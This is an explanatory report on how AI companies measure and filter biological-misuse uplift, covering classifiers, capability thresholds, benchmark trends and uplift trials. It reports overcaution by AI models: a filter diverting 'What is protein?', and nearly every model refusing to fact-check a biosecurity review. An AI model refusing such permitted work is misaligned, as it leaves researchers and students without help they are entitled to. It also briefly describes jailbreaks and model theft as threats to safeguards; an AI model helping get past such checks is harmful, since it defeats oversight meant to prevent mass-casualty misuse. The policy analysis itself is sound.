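# AI and biological misuse: gradual or sudden risk, and the case for and against broad biology filters

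## What is AI uplift in biology, and how does a biology filter work?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can explain biology, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. These abilities are useful to students, doctors and drug developers, but could also be useful to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The companies with the most capable models therefore test how much their models would help such a person, and several run automated filters that block some biology requests.

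People disagree about how much a filter should block. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would stop many harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company accepted this because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. Critics answer that AI's abilities in biology grow gradually, which leaves time to respond.

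### Uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they already have. A model's score on a biology exam does not measure it, because a model could answer every question correctly and still give little uplift if the person would have found the same answers with a search engine.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task. If that chance is p₁ with the model and p₀ without it, uplift can be expressed as the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁/p₀. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. A ratio is little help in judging danger without p₀, because tripling a chance of one in a thousand gives three in a thousand, while tripling a chance of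 one in five gives three in five.

Researchers usually measure uplift with a controlled trial. They give two groups the same task, one with the internet and the other with the internet plus the model, and compare the results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan a hypothetical attack. One group had basic internet resources, the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A written plan falls far short of a weapon, and Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies because they don't test access to materials, hands-on skill or persistence.

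*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study that separated knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", meaning better performance at the bench. Researchers observed people with no laboratory experience attempting a common but complex procedure, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others with the internet alone. The study was too small to give statistically significant results, but the distinction matters for later claims about uplift because a model may help a person write a much better plan without helping them carry it out.

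The measured uplift also depends heavily on what the comparison group can use. Search engines now include AI-written answers, so a group with "only the internet" gets some AI help too, and participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, lists both problems. Either one can shrink the measured gap between the groups even if the model helps just as much.

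Companies must also choose a baseline against which to measure uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, surveyed its members' practice in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025). Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. The choice affects whether a slow rise in uplift is visible. Suppose each new model helps novices slightly more than the last. A company that compares each release with whatever else is available that month, including earlier models, will find a small uplift each time, while a company that compares each release with the internet of 2023 will see the gains add up. A moving baseline is useful for measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other models and sources already make available, but it can hide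 a large total increase. A fixed year avoids that problem, though the Forum doubted that one would stay useful as the surrounding technology changed.

The term "uplift" has no agreed definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting ones. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI safety institute has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used the term for changes between model versions, with no human in the comparison. Companies also say they worry about "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, but the Forum conceded that no one had defined how much that is.

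### Novices and experts

AI models help novices and experts in different ways. A model can give a novice basic knowledge, sort reliable instructions from bad ones and explain what went wrong. Experts already have most of this knowledge and judgment. In their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and troubleshooting support more than new foundational competence. People with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers.

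Relative gains can mislead here too. A state weapons programme may get little relative uplift because it starts from a high level, but Chan and colleagues point out that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when the programme has specialists, equipment and private data. They want separate estimates for each kind of user, and they warn against directly comparing results from written tests with those from laboratories.

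Helping novices could let many more people produce a weapon that already exists, while helping experts could let a few capable teams produce something new and worse. Companies therefore set separate capability thresholds for the two risks. These are levels of model ability, defined in advance, at which they say stronger safeguards are necessary. As of the Forum's 2025 survey, firms fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help to people with little skill.

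### Dual-use biology

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and methods serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine will protect against. A vaccine developer and someone who wants to cause the disease may ask about growing it in identical words.

Legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is asking and why, which is seldom clear from the text of a request. Anthropic notes that people with harmful aims can exploit this by presenting their task as ordinary research. A rule based on topic alone will therefore either help the occasional attacker by allowing the topic or turn away vaccine developers by blocking it.

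### Two pictures of how the risk grows

*Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist's guest post of June 2026 on the Cremieux blog, argues that AI's help in biology grows gradually enough for society to give a measured response. The biologist argues that new technologies tend to arrive in sequence, soon after the earlier ones they depend on. Experiments on living systems also slow progress, because they take time and reasoning cannot replace their results. The biologist grants that a model which failed at school chemistry one day and directed the making of a chemical weapon the next would be cause for concern, but thinks both AI and science advance gradually, "even if at a rapid clip".

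This argument applies better to new weapons than to existing ones. Inventing a pathogen may well have to wait for other technologies and slow experiments, but a novice who wants to repeat what specialists can already do only needs to be taught how.

Amodei argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that in biology the same person rarely has both. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly trained and disciplined, with a career to lose. If a model could guide an ordinary person through the whole process, correcting mistakes over weeks or months as technical support does with a computer fault, people with the motive but not the training would gain the ability. The danger would then change in kind, because scarce expertise would no longer limit who could attempt an attack. Amodei does not expect attacks to follow at once, and concedes that most disturbed individuals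 may not have the patience. But he claims that across millions of people and several years, the risk of a major attack becomes serious.

That argument does not require a sudden leap in what models can do, but a leap could also happen. In a July 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that AI agents combined with specialised biological tools may have capabilities that do not show when developers evaluate each alone. If so, steady scores on separate tests would be poor evidence that the risk is steady.

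Warnings with several levels make sense if the danger grows gradually, while a single warning is better suited to a danger that begins at a threshold. That threshold is hard to find in practice. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's expectation that companies may spend significant time in a "zone of ambiguity", where tests cannot clearly classify a model as safe or dangerous. A company in that position still has to decide what its model will answer, and it uses the filter to enforce that decision.

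### A biology filter, step by step

Anthropic's filters start with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that separate allowed content from restricted content. In a simple example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. Harder cases need detailed rules about both what to allow and what to block. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a general safety filter that anyone can download, uses rules that name the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism, historical discussion and high-level education. A list of topics can't make this distinction, because one topic often includes both harmful and legitimate content.

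Anthropic then used Claude to turn the rules into training examples, which were artificial requests and answers for each class of content. There were many of these, in varied languages and styles, so that the filter would recognise the same material in different forms. Anthropic also added a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor to teach the filter what to allow.

Developers use these examples to train a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. The classifier gives each one a score, in effect an estimate of how likely the text is to belong to that category. Developers choose a cut-off, and the system flags whatever scores above it. The score rates only the text, not the person who wrote it, so a vaccine developer's question can score as high as an attacker's.

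A system may refuse a flagged request. With Fable 5, the system instead falls back to a less capable model (Claude Opus 5 since August 2026), which answers the request. This may make almost no difference to someone who wants a blood test explained, but a researcher who needs the stronger model doesn't get its help.

### Two errors and one cut-off

A classifier can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a request in the restricted category (a false negative). In one false positive, during the week of Fable 5's launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and got a fallback (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*).

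Some harmless questions closely resemble restricted ones, so their scores overlap and no single cut-off can avoid both errors. The invented figures below illustrate this for 100,000 biology requests, of which 100 belong to the restricted category.

| Cut-off | Restricted requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 100 |
| Middle | 10 | 2,000 |
| Low | 1 | 30,000 |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle catches 20 more restricted requests and flags 1,900 more harmless ones, or 95 for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches only nine more restricted requests and flags about 3,100 more harmless ones for each. At the middle setting, the classifier flags just 2% of harmless requests, yet they make up about 96% of everything it flags.

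Developers sometimes choose to block requests that are very likely harmless because they lie near the restricted category. This band of requests is called a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a larger margin in the company's cybersecurity classifiers, which work in the same way, blocks more benign requests and lets fewer harmful ones through. A broad filter is one that blocks much more biology than its developer thinks dangerous.

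A filter's breadth depends on both its cut-off and its written rules. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 restrict dual-use work, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company therefore doesn't count a vaccine developer blocked under these rules as a false positive, because the classifier did what the rules required. False positives can fall while such researchers remain blocked.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both takes a classifier that tells the two groups apart more accurately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one way to do this. A first check, which uses the model's internal activity and needs very little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads the request and answer together. The first check can have many false positives because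 a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, whereas the original version had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. But Anthropic's 2025 classifiers covered a narrow class of weapons-related information, which most ordinary traffic does not resemble. Dual-use biology is harder to filter because a vaccine developer and an attacker may send the same sentence, and even an excellent classifier could not tell them apart from that sentence alone.

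## What makes a company declare a biology threshold crossed?

Anthropic based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on promises to strengthen safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold. It also committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

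A biology threshold gives a warning that is either off or on, and it switches on when the company judges that a model has crossed the threshold. The company's staff have to make that yes-or-no judgment from test scores, trial results and expert opinions, which seldom all support the same conclusion.

### Agreement on help to non-experts

The Frontier Model Forum found that companies had mostly settled on defining thresholds by a model's abilities, as a compromise between two other options. The amount of computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. An estimated probability of catastrophe measures danger directly, but nobody can calculate it reliably.

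The Forum also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had converged on nearly the same biology threshold. Each company considers whether a model would significantly help people with little scientific expertise obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them.

The details still differ enough for a model to cross one company's line and not another's. A model crosses Amazon's line only if a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon with its help. Microsoft has three levels, and a model reaches the lowest by giving some help to an expert working on a known threat.

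The Forum treats a crossing as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards. It does not treat it as proof that an attack has become feasible, because an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. It advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence. Relevant abilities include expert-level scientific reasoning, helping someone acquire materials, and doing biological research without human direction. The Forum acknowledges that no one yet knows which combination of results shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

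### The definitions

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. The table gives the wording in force under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It also gives the OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds that the Forum recorded in May 2025. OpenAI's thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company said in May 2026 was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

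| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining, and then using, known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Developing and using a novel weapon, from design to release, without recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need |
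| OpenAI High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats, with meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model, connected to equipment, completes the full production cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention |
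| Google DeepMind (May 2025) | An actor with few resources | Significant help with dual-use scientific protocols that substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties |

CB-2 covers only weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic also compares the need for a specialist with what it would be in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The phrase "significantly help" in CB-1 is ambiguous in the same way. If a model lets one novice in ten thousand succeed, the danger depends on how many people try, and neither company's definition includes that number.

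### What each crossing triggers

Anthropic applies a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to a model that reaches CB-1. The package includes safety classifiers, with exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic also guards against theft of the model's parameters and pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards.

For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider set of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

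Anthropic's policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to meeting on its own. At CB-2, it recommends that developers have a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get reliable help by jailbreaking or stealing the model.

OpenAI's rules for High and Critical models differ mainly in when they require safeguards. According to an announcement quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because theft or misuse inside the company could do harm before release.

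### Claude Opus 4: a precaution

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It had not confirmed that the model had done so.

That was enough because Anthropic had changed its policy in October 2024. Under the original policy, staff ran tests specified in advance. Version 2.0 instead required them to make the case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. If they could not, the stronger safeguards applied. A model whose evidence is unclear therefore gets the same treatment as one clearly above the threshold.

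Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes mixed evidence on Opus 4. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model over three days. They saw substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a biological weapon, but also critical errors that would stop many attackers. In the trial of written attack plans, the measured uplift was 2.53 times, below the 2.8 Anthropic had set for ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, had improved too little to concern the specialists, and Anthropic kept it under the lighter ASL-2 protections.

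If Anthropic had relied on the trial alone, it would not have activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Activating them makes sense as a precaution, because failing to protect a model that needed them could contribute to a mass killing. The 2025 classifiers were narrow, so they would inconvenience few people even if the model didn't need them.

Since the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it measures with automated tests. It reserves the expensive uplift trials for weaker models, where the results could still change the safeguards. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it means Anthropic can treat models as possibly past the CB-1 threshold for years without establishing whether any of them has crossed it.

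### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that this uncertainty was a general problem. When it announced the third version of its policy, it admitted that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

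A model that fails a virology exam probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, so knowledge tests are a good way to identify models that are too weak to pose much risk. Passing does not show that a model would provide uplift, meaning that it would make an attacker more capable.

Laboratory trials provide better evidence, but they take a long time. Anthropic supported an extensive one and still called the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. In the February report, the company also said it was unsure because it did not know how skilled real attackers would be, and because experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn theory into results.

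Anthropic could act despite the uncertainty by adding the safeguards itself. But it had also hoped that crossing the threshold would bring agreement, because it could show its evidence to governments and competitors and persuade them to act too. The uncertainty made this harder, because "we cannot rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument to people outside the company, who would bear the burden of new rules.

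Version 3 of the policy therefore separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had found its lists of controls for future capability levels too rigid, so it dropped them and asked instead for a strong argument that a model is safe. It also gave up its promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever competitors did, reasoning that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

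### Mythos 5: treated as CB-1, close to CB-2

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day, 9 June 2026, to a few trusted partners without the extra safeguards.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had rewritten the definition of CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern". The older version covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams produce novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new version lowered the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19, but raised the required help, so that a model now had to substitute for a world-leading specialist.

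That change affected how Anthropic judged the June findings. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model did not cross CB-2 because speeding up a team of experts is different from replacing the specialist they lack. Under the older wording, the same finding would arguably have satisfied the part about help, and the verdict would have depended on how destructive the resulting weapon could be.

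Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to be certain whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, but that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. The automated results were mixed. The model scored 0.56 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.22. On two longer virology tasks, it scored 0.91 and 0.77, against a mark of 0.80 for notable capability. Anthropic didn't find the lower score reassuring, because the model had given shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded. Given the strength of the model and its predecessors, Anthropic said it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary.

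Anthropic found CB-2 much harder to judge. Its strongest evidence for a crossing came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the teams with general microbiologists outscored all three teams with plant disease specialists on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

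Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could substitute for rare expertise on at least some tasks. But six teams and one task are little evidence for that. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model helped.

Other evidence also pointed towards CB-2. Some outside experts reported that Mythos 5 did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. The model was also better than its predecessors at predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy would assemble correctly.

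Anthropic weighed this against two main weaknesses. Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also showed poor strategic judgment and sometimes went ahead with plans despite having found flaws in them. Anthropic added that AI models usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that it had not checked in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. Without that check, the model's biological ability could be higher or lower than the other evidence suggests.

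Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold but had not crossed it. The company called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

Anthropic then gave Fable 5 the usual ASL-3 classifiers to block help with known weapons, and added the broad biology filter because of the risk from novel ones. Vetted researchers were to get access to the full model through a separate programme. These measures closely resemble what Anthropic's policy prescribes for a model that has crossed CB-2. Anthropic therefore applied the broad filter because it judged the model to be close to the threshold, even though it had formally concluded that the model had not crossed it.

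Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's parameters. Its own recommendations for the whole industry call for security that would make this unlikely for CB-2 models. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed the CB-2 threshold, the gap between its security and its recommendations would have been much more conspicuous.

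### Commitment in advance

A fixed threshold is attractive mainly because a company commits to it before it has a valuable product waiting for release. Anthropic says its policy worked this way. The company had to have ASL-3 protections ready for models that needed them, which led it to develop better classifiers, and other companies then introduced similar ones for biological weapons. The Opus 4 decision supports this account, since Anthropic took on the burden of new safeguards even though the model had fallen short of a preset mark.

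The commitment is weaker than it looks because the company that makes it can also rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3, and it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3, which it described as non-binding, also included a slower, more thorough check of past conversations. By February 2026, it had given this check lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. Anthropic introduced the new definition of CB-2 when it was about to release Mythos 5.

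Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It argued, for example, that the danger at this level comes mostly from large numbers of users getting past the filter, and not from the few employees able to steal a model. It also publishes its revisions, so outsiders can compare the versions. Some of the changes may well have improved the policy, and it makes sense for a company to revise a threshold written in 2023 as it learns more. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can redefine shortly before it applies.

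### Clarity to outsiders

The label "treated as CB-1" also covers models that Anthropic assessed very differently. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, whereas it thought Mythos 5 was close to a far more serious one. It later gave Claude Opus 5 the same status, CB-1 but not CB-2. Although a fixed threshold should give the public a simple answer, readers who want to know how the danger has changed must study the long documents behind the label. This is one reason some people propose intermediate levels.

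Cybersecurity offers a useful comparison. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the level.

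Biology has had no such resolution at CB-1 since May 2025. This is probably partly because testers can check under controlled conditions whether a model can break into a real, well-protected computer system, but no responsible tester can ask novices to build a biological weapon. A biology warning may therefore stay provisional for much longer.

Outsiders could trust a provisional warning more if someone independent had checked it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's September 2026 model, agreed with the company that the model probably did not cross CB-2, but criticised the process. The decision rested mostly on the subjective judgments of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had let outside organisations test an early version of the model for other risks, but disclosed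 no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks.

Anthropic's policy does not require an outside review solely because a model crosses CB-1 or CB-2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a risk report. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

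## Has measured uplift risen gradually or in jumps?

AI models' scores on biology tests have risen fairly steadily over the past three years. Uplift is harder to trace because researchers have measured it only a few times and have rarely used the same design twice. The results are consistent with either a gradual rise or a jump.

The evidence comes from tests of models alone and from trials with people, either at a computer or in a laboratory. Only the tests of models alone are quick enough to repeat for every release.

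### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical work in a virology laboratory, many of them about why an experiment failed. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, designed it to cover tacit knowledge. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

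OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on a virology test in April 2025, higher than 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert who had taken the test. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 also did so when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, scoring 52.0%. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 56% for Mythos 5 on a virology test with the same expert average. Scores rose about 12 points in 14 months with no obvious jump, although Anthropic ran its own test and may have used different settings.

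Comparisons with experts make the same progress look more abrupt. According to Anthropic, Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. Experts' scores cover a limited range, so a model that improves at a constant pace passes most experts quickly. Suppose 90% of experts score between 15% and 30%, with the rest split evenly above and below, and a model gains 10 points a year. It will go from outscoring 5% of experts to 95% in 18 months, and its ranking will barely change after that.

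### How refusals distort scores

A model that refuses a question gets no credit for knowing the answer, so stronger safeguards can look like lost ability. Another SecureBio test covers pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it and refused almost nothing. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

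Researchers can count refusals as wrong answers or leave them out, and both methods can mislead. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but refuses 35. If the refused questions are typical, it will get 39 of the other 65 right. Counting refusals as wrong then gives 39%, while leaving them out gives the true 60%. But a model probably refuses the questions about the most dangerous work, which may also be the hardest. If it could answer only 14 of the refused questions correctly, it will get 46 of the other 65 right, and leaving out the refusals gives 71%, which is too high. The few questions that Opus 4 answered are therefore weak evidence of how it would have done on the rest.

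Refusals can also create a false jump. Suppose a company strengthens one model's safeguards, which lowers its score, and then gives testers its next model with the filter off. The score will rise sharply even if both models know the same amount. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biology filter off, and warned that one comparison with GPT-5.4 was inconclusive because the older model's refusals included those made by its filter. GPT-5.5 also sometimes declined a task and then completed part of it, so testers can't always classify an answer as either a refusal or an attempt.

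Refusals have even hindered research on the tests. Turner (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers for *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, mostly to examine how far benchmark scores are from an estimate of real danger. Turner tried to use AI agents to fact-check a draft, but nearly every model refused because of the subject, so Turner finished the fact-checking by hand.

### The Bio Capabilities Index

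SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with standard scoring. SecureBio runs the benchmarks with the same settings for every model. Its public dashboard covers nine companies and more than three years.

The index uses the same method as a general index of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI. That method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and it looks for the values that best fit all the scores through this formula:

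expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The formula describes an S-shaped curve, so a single benchmark is a poor guide to the pace of progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose ability rises from three units below the benchmark's difficulty to two units below will see its score rise from 5% to 12%. The same one-unit gain around the middle of the curve raises the score from 38% to 62%, and near the top it raises the score from 88% to 95%. Scores on this benchmark alone would therefore show a slow start, a jump and a plateau, even though ability grew in equal steps. Combining easy and hard benchmarks removes much of this distortion.

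SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise in the index over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse risky tasks, but the overall trend is upward even when refusals count against them. SecureBio expects dangerous ability in biology to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, probably without a single clear threshold.

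This is probably the best public evidence for gradual progress, but it covers only what models can do in tests. A point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of danger. One ten-point gain might make no difference to a novice in a laboratory, while the next might supply the last piece of help the novice needed. The index could therefore rise at a constant rate while uplift stayed near zero for years and then rose steeply.

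### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests of eight AI developers in June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three most common public benchmarks, all but the VCT were already largely saturated.

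Ho and Berg also doubted that some of these benchmarks measured anything an attacker would need. One section of LAB-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could read the correct protocol.

Newer benchmarks test AI agents on longer tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares agents with PhD biologists on computer-based and laboratory automation tasks. The agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on tasks that followed a well-documented procedure.

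Models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different benchmark from LAB-Bench, contains 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The agent sees the evidence that scientists had at a certain point and must choose the next step. Graders check its choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the scientists decided. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. If they lack judgment rather than knowledge, a modest improvement in judgment might raise results on many tasks at once.

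In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI argued that older benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of everyday lab work because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers.

Such replacements are necessary, but each one interrupts the series of comparable scores. A model that scored 90% on a saturated test and 41% on a new one has not become worse. Researchers can connect the old and new results only by also giving the new test to older models, which companies eventually withdraw.

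### Written attack plans

The earliest controlled studies of uplift asked people to plan a hypothetical attack. In a 2024 RAND study, 36 people with varied levels of expertise used either the internet alone or the internet and one of two 2023 models. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference between the plans. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. The participants used ordinary versions of the models and lost time to refusals, so the study may have understated what the models could do.

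OpenAI published a larger study in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had a research version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students' scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

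Anthropic's 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4 had a much clearer result, a 2.53-fold uplift. That was about half of the fivefold increase that Anthropic had said would mean "significant additional risk". Anthropic described the trial as an important update to the RAND experiment, which had used far weaker models.

Ho and Berg pointed out that fivefold uplift, the level Anthropic associated with significant risk, might be impossible to reach. The control group's baseline was 25%, so if scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift is fourfold. Anthropic had not published the grading rubric or the range of possible scores, so outsiders could not tell whether the fivefold mark made sense. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified.

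The uplift ratio also has a ceiling, because scores cannot exceed 100%. The Opus 4 group scored about 63%, or 2.53 times the baseline of 25%. A much better model could add at most another 37 points, so a series of such trials would appear to level off even if the models' help continued to grow.

Anthropic has since run trials with PhD-level biologists. With Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, they scored 1.97 times as high as a control group on a virology planning task. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview reported in 2026, biologists scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, and graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The second ratio is lower, at 1.7, but this does not show that uplift fell, because even a perfect score of 1 would be only 2.7 times the control group's 0.37.

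### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use AI to do work that normally requires biological training. They used eight benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people with scientific and programming experience did the coding tasks, each working either with AI or without it. The models dated from the first half of 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for part of the study, Claude Opus 4.

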